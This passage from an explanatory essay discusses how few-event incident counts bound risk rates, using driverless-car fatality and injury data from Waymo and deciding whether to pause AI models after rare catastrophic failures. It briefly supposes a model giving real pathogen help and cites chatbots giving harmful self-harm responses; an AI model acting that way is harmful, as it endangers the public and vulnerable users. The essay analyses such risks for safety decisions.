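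A handful of events leaves almost as much uncertainty. For a count of three, the exact 95% interval for the underlying average is 0.6 to 8.8. With an average of 0.6, three or more events would occur only 2.5% of the time, and with an average of 8.8, three or fewer would be equally rare. Three incidents in a million sessions could therefore come from a system that averages 0.6 incidents per million or from one 14 times as dangerous. If incidents doubled to six the next year with the same amount of use, that would be weak evidence of increased risk, because nine incidents falling at random across two equally risky years would split at least that unevenly about half the time.

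### 275 million miles

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applied this reasoning to driverless cars. Road crashes in the United States killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars' death rate was no higher, a company would have to run them for 3 / 0.0000000109, or about 275 million miles, without a single death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years. Estimating a rate of that size to within 20% would take 96 deaths and 8.8 billion miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone could not establish the cars' safety before the public used them.

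Waymo has now covered that distance, mostly by running a taxi service. It reports 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026, so at its recent pace it would have passed 275 million in July. *Has a Waymo Car Ever Caused a Fatal Accident?* (Reyes, 2026) lists three fatal crashes involving Waymos, in San Francisco in January 2025, Tempe in September 2025 and Dallas in August 2026. Reyes, an injury lawyer, found nothing to establish that a Waymo had caused any of the deaths. In Dallas, according to the police and Waymo, an SUV hit a pedestrian and threw him into the path of an empty Waymo that had slowed to about 5 miles per hour.

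Two of these crashes happened before July 2026. At the human rate that Kalra and Paddock used, 271.3 million miles would produce about three deaths. The exact interval for two events is 0.2 to 7.2, so the true rate could be anywhere from less than a tenth of the human rate to more than twice it.

An analyst could count only deaths that a Waymo caused, which may be zero, but would then have to exclude blameless drivers from the human figure too. The 1.09 figure is also a national average that includes freeways and country roads. The calculation assumes that neither the system nor its use changes, as the reliability researcher Lorenzo Strigini points out in a message quoted by Jones (2025) in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*. Waymo has changed its software, cities and roads many times.

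The evidence on serious injuries is much better, even though it also rests on very few events. Waymo reports 55 fewer crashes involving a serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance, a 95% reduction. That implies about three crashes instead of 58. Applying the interval of 0.6 to 8.8 gives a reduction of between 85% and 99%, provided the 58 is right. The count of three is informative because it is so far below 58, unlike a count of two when three were expected.

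### When one failure is too many

It is wrong to wait for a rate estimate when a single failure could be catastrophic. Estimating the rate to within 20% takes 96 events, which would be unacceptable if each event could help someone start a pandemic. Even a million runs without a failure would be consistent with a rate that produces three pandemics in the next million runs.

The decision then depends on the stakes. Suppose a lab finds one transcript in which its model gave a user real help with a pathogen. Pausing the model for a month would cost $50 million, and a pandemic would cost $1 trillion. The pause is worthwhile if it lowers the probability of a pandemic by more than

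$50 million / $1 trillion = 1 in 20,000

No incident database could measure a probability that small. The lab has to judge it from the transcript by considering how useful the help was, whether the same request works again, and how many people could have made that request.

This argument can justify too much, since anyone can imagine a trillion-dollar disaster and demand a pause. It is much stronger when a real event or a demonstrated mechanism supports it, and when the pause has an end date and a plan for collecting better evidence. The CDC's suspension met both conditions. According to a September 2026 headline shown beside Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026), OpenAI also paused model training to build more safeguards after dozens of incidents there and at Anthropic.

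### Total harm and harm per use

Victims and public services have to deal with total harm, whatever the rate. In Mengesha and colleagues' estimate, the number of bad chatbot responses about self-harm rose by two thirds even as the rate fell. If a fixed share of the people who received them called a crisis line, the line would need two thirds more staff to answer their calls.

Whether a rising incident count means more harm overall depends on what the system replaces. Waymo's figures imply that its cars had about 183 crashes with injuries, where human drivers would have had 1,024 over the same distance. That is 841 fewer crashes if every Waymo trip replaced a trip in an ordinary car, but 183 more if all the passengers would otherwise have stayed at home. Waymo reduces the total number of injury crashes as long as more than about 18% of its miles replace human driving of average risk. Nobody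 has a comparable figure for chatbots, because nobody knows how many people who confide in one would otherwise have talked to a doctor, a friend or no one.

### Matching the decision to the evidence

| Decision | Is a count enough? |
|---|---|
| Investigate | Yes. One credible event can be enough. |
| Pause | Yes, if the possible harm is severe compared with the cost of pausing. |
| Repair | Yes, once somebody has found the cause. |
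| Plan help for victims | Yes, if the count is nearly complete or somebody can estimate what it misses. |
| Rank systems | No. This needs rates from similar use and equally thorough searches. |
| Credit a safeguard | No. This needs an estimate of the rate without it. |
| Declare a trend in risk | No. This needs exposure and reporting over time, and enough events. |

On November 30, 2026, Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles twice, once because some had entered closed freeway lanes and once because some had not stayed stopped for police hand signals (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). The incidents were good reasons to repair the software, but two recalls in a day don't show that Waymo is more dangerous than a rival that drives less or searches less thoroughly for faults.

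Using a base rate to dismiss a serious signal is as much an error as neglecting the base rate. In 1999, an official who trusted the expected number of blocked bowels would have cleared a vaccine that was causing them. The arithmetic was correct, but it compared an incomplete count of reported cases with a complete count of expected ones. Someone who dismisses the labs' tens of thousands of recorded incidents because the models ran many millions of times could be making the same mistake.

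A good rate for one harm also doesn't justify dismissing a report of another. The school bus incidents caused no collisions, so they would not have raised Waymo's crash rate. Yarin and Anand, who both worked on passenger safety at the ride-hailing company Lyft, similarly argue in *Why Crash Rate Only Tells Half of the AV Safety Story* (2026) that a robotaxi can avoid every crash and still fail to keep its riders safe.

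A regulator should ask for the denominator while it investigates, but it should not have to wait for the answer before acting. AI companies hold most of the usage data, so if regulators could act only on rates, a company could block them by withholding its figures.
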